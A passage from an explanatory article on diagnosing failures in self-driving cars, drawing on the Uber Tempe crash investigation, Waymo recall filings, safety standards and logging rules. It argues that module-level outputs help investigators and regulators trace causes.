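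The logs show that the classifier kept changing its output, but not why. They also came from Uber, the company under investigation. Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data at the investigators' request, and its chief of staff belonged to the group that wrote the report on the automation. Investigators could compare the logged speed with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two sources agreed, but they had no second record of the classes and predicted paths.

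If Uber had used a single network, investigators could still have seen that the car failed to brake, and someone could still have replayed the sensor data. But investigators would have had no list of the changing classes assigned to the pedestrian, and they would have had to probe or alter the network's internal activity to find the cause. The modular design also made the fault possible, because the rule that discarded the pedestrian's history was part of the link between two stages, and a single network would not have needed it.

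### Causes outside the software

In its official probable cause, NTSB cited the operator's distraction by her phone and did not mention a module. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video and had spent about a third of her driving time on public roads looking down towards the phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

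The investigators also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had no corporate safety plan. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, yet the system could not assign a pedestrian that goal. The investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did as further factors.

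Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre got broadly similar results with a real Volvo and a moving dummy.

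An engineer who read only the module logs would have learned about the classifier and the rule that discarded history. Investigators found the other causes through an inward-facing camera, phone records, interviews and company documents. Better modules might have saved the woman's life, but the test programme would still have been unsafe because the company didn't plan for jaywalkers or supervise its operators.

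### What recall filings reveal

Few failures get an investigation like this. More often, the public learns about a defect from a recall filing, a form that manufacturers send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has fields for the defect, its cause and the component involved. Waymo filed several in 2025 and 2026, and they contain much less detail than the Tempe logs.

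None of the four Waymo recall filings names a component smaller than the complete driving system. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the recalled equipment as the driving software, and the three later filings describe it in much the same way. The later filings also have no entry under "Description of the cause". The lack of detail isn't only Waymo's choice, because the component code in NHTSA's letter (2026) acknowledging one of the recalls is no more specific than self-driving software.

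The written descriptions are more useful. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo traced this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The system already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and drove on.

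This looks like the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues warned about. The older features didn't cause the problem until someone changed the predictions they relied on. According to the filing, the first known case was on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the behaviour and wrote a fix in October, which made the cars prioritise waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. All affected cars had the fix by 17 November.

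The repair may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo's diagnosis could have been correct but incomplete, or a different fault could be producing the same behaviour. The filing includes no logs or test results, so readers can't tell which.

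A second set of failures is harder to attribute to one module. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp, which suggests a perception error. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking a closed lane. For these, the filing says that the system gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error. It does not specify which applied to each car.

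Waymo's repair covered both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways in late June, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall covering 4,488 vehicles, without a final fix. No one reported a collision or injury.

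The California regulator could tell from the cars' behaviour that they kept entering places where people were working, without knowing which module was at fault. A module-level diagnosis would be more useful for deciding when to let the cars back, because it would help the regulator judge whether a proposed fix dealt with the cause.

Another filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a car that detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. If that account is right, the main problem came after detection, which comes close to ruling out perception as the cause. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely, which it could do without changing any module.

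Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, and the car was then in a collision. The public account does not say how the system handled the interruption. It may have lost track of the officer, as Antonante and colleagues' monitor lost track of the deer, or it may have kept track of the officer but lost the instruction. These faults would need different repairs.

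These filings show that a company may know much more about a fault than it has to publish. They can't show whether modular systems produce better public explanations, because they all come from one company, Waymo, whose system combines large jointly trainable models with readable outputs. NHTSA and NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and their investigations could produce a more detailed public account.

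### What standards and laws require

Antonante and colleagues argue that regulators can use information about specific faults to trace the steps that led to an accident, and even determine who was responsible. They add that a moving car mainly needs to detect which outputs are unreliable, while designers and regulators learn more from knowing which module failed.

The main safety standards don't require separate perception modules. Antonante and colleagues described three of them in 2022:

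- ISO 26262 deals with risks from faults in a vehicle's electronic systems. It says little about algorithms, so it fits badly when a detector runs exactly as programmed and still misses a pedestrian.
- ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure, including risks from unexpected driving conditions, but its advice on development is fairly general.
- UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

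ISO 26262 lists modularity among the properties of good software design, but this concerns how engineers organise code, so a company could still put a single network inside one well-separated piece of software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles but doesn't require a separate pedestrian detector either.

Logging rules also require less data than the investigators had in Tempe. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically so that their operation can be traced. But cars fall largely under the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, and the Act's logging duty doesn't specify a record of every module's output. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as the system switching on, a request for the driver to take over, or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. A record like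 that from Tempe would have shown that the system was on and that the operator took over 0.02 seconds before impact, but not how the system's classification of the pedestrian changed.

### From a module's error rate to the risk of a crash

A company that builds a safety case from modules has to show how errors in each one affect the risk of a crash. For a pedestrian detector, a simple version is

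$$\text{crashes per hour} = r \times P(\text{dangerous miss}) \times P(\text{nothing else prevents the crash})$$

where $r$ is how often a pedestrian is in the car's path. The second term is the chance that the detector misses her for long enough to matter.

The usual test score doesn't provide that second term. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them, and that a miss becomes dangerous only if it lasts a full second. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. If the detector instead misses the same 1% of people in every image, perhaps because they use wheelchairs, the chance is 1%. With one pedestrian in the car's path every 100 hours, that is a dangerous miss every 10,000 hours. If a separate emergency brake prevents nine out of ten of the resulting crashes, there is one crash every 100,000 hours.

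Both detectors would get the same score on a set of unrelated photographs. To tell them apart, engineers need to test on continuous recordings and report results separately for different groups of people.

The Tempe crash shows that even this may not be enough. The system tracked the woman until the crash, so it would have scored excellently on a test of detection alone. But the prediction stage also needed a stable classification of her. A safety case therefore has to measure whatever the next module relies on, and engineers may not know what that is until something goes wrong.

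Modules make this kind of argument possible because engineers can test each term separately. A company with a single network would have to rely more on how the complete car behaves. Antonante and colleagues note that demonstrating safety by counting crashes can take billions of miles, and that the test should be repeated after every software update. A system with entangled modules needs the same retesting.

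### Do readable outputs help people find errors?

The operator in Tempe got very little from the modules. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement, and she could tap it to report unusual events. It didn't warn her while the system was switching between object classes, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. An earlier alert might have helped, but a list of objects on the screen probably wouldn't have, since she wasn't watching the road either.

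Trained investigators have more time and more motivation. The Tempe investigation is good evidence that they can use module logs to work out what happened, but it was only one case, and nobody gave a second team just the video and the car's speed to see whether it would reach the same conclusions. De Fauw and colleagues' eye-scan study had no such comparison either.

Readable information can also make people too confident, as Colin and colleagues found when people described the features of image networks. Even the captioning system's designers misjudged which module most needed improving.

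A direct test would give two groups of investigators the same failures, whose causes the researchers already know. One group would see the module outputs, and the other only the sensor recordings and the car's behaviour. Researchers could compare how often each group found the cause, how long it took and how confident people were when they were wrong. Some failures should involve misleading outputs, because an investigator who trusts them could do worse than one who never saw them. For example, an object list might omit a pedestrian when the planner can bypass the list.
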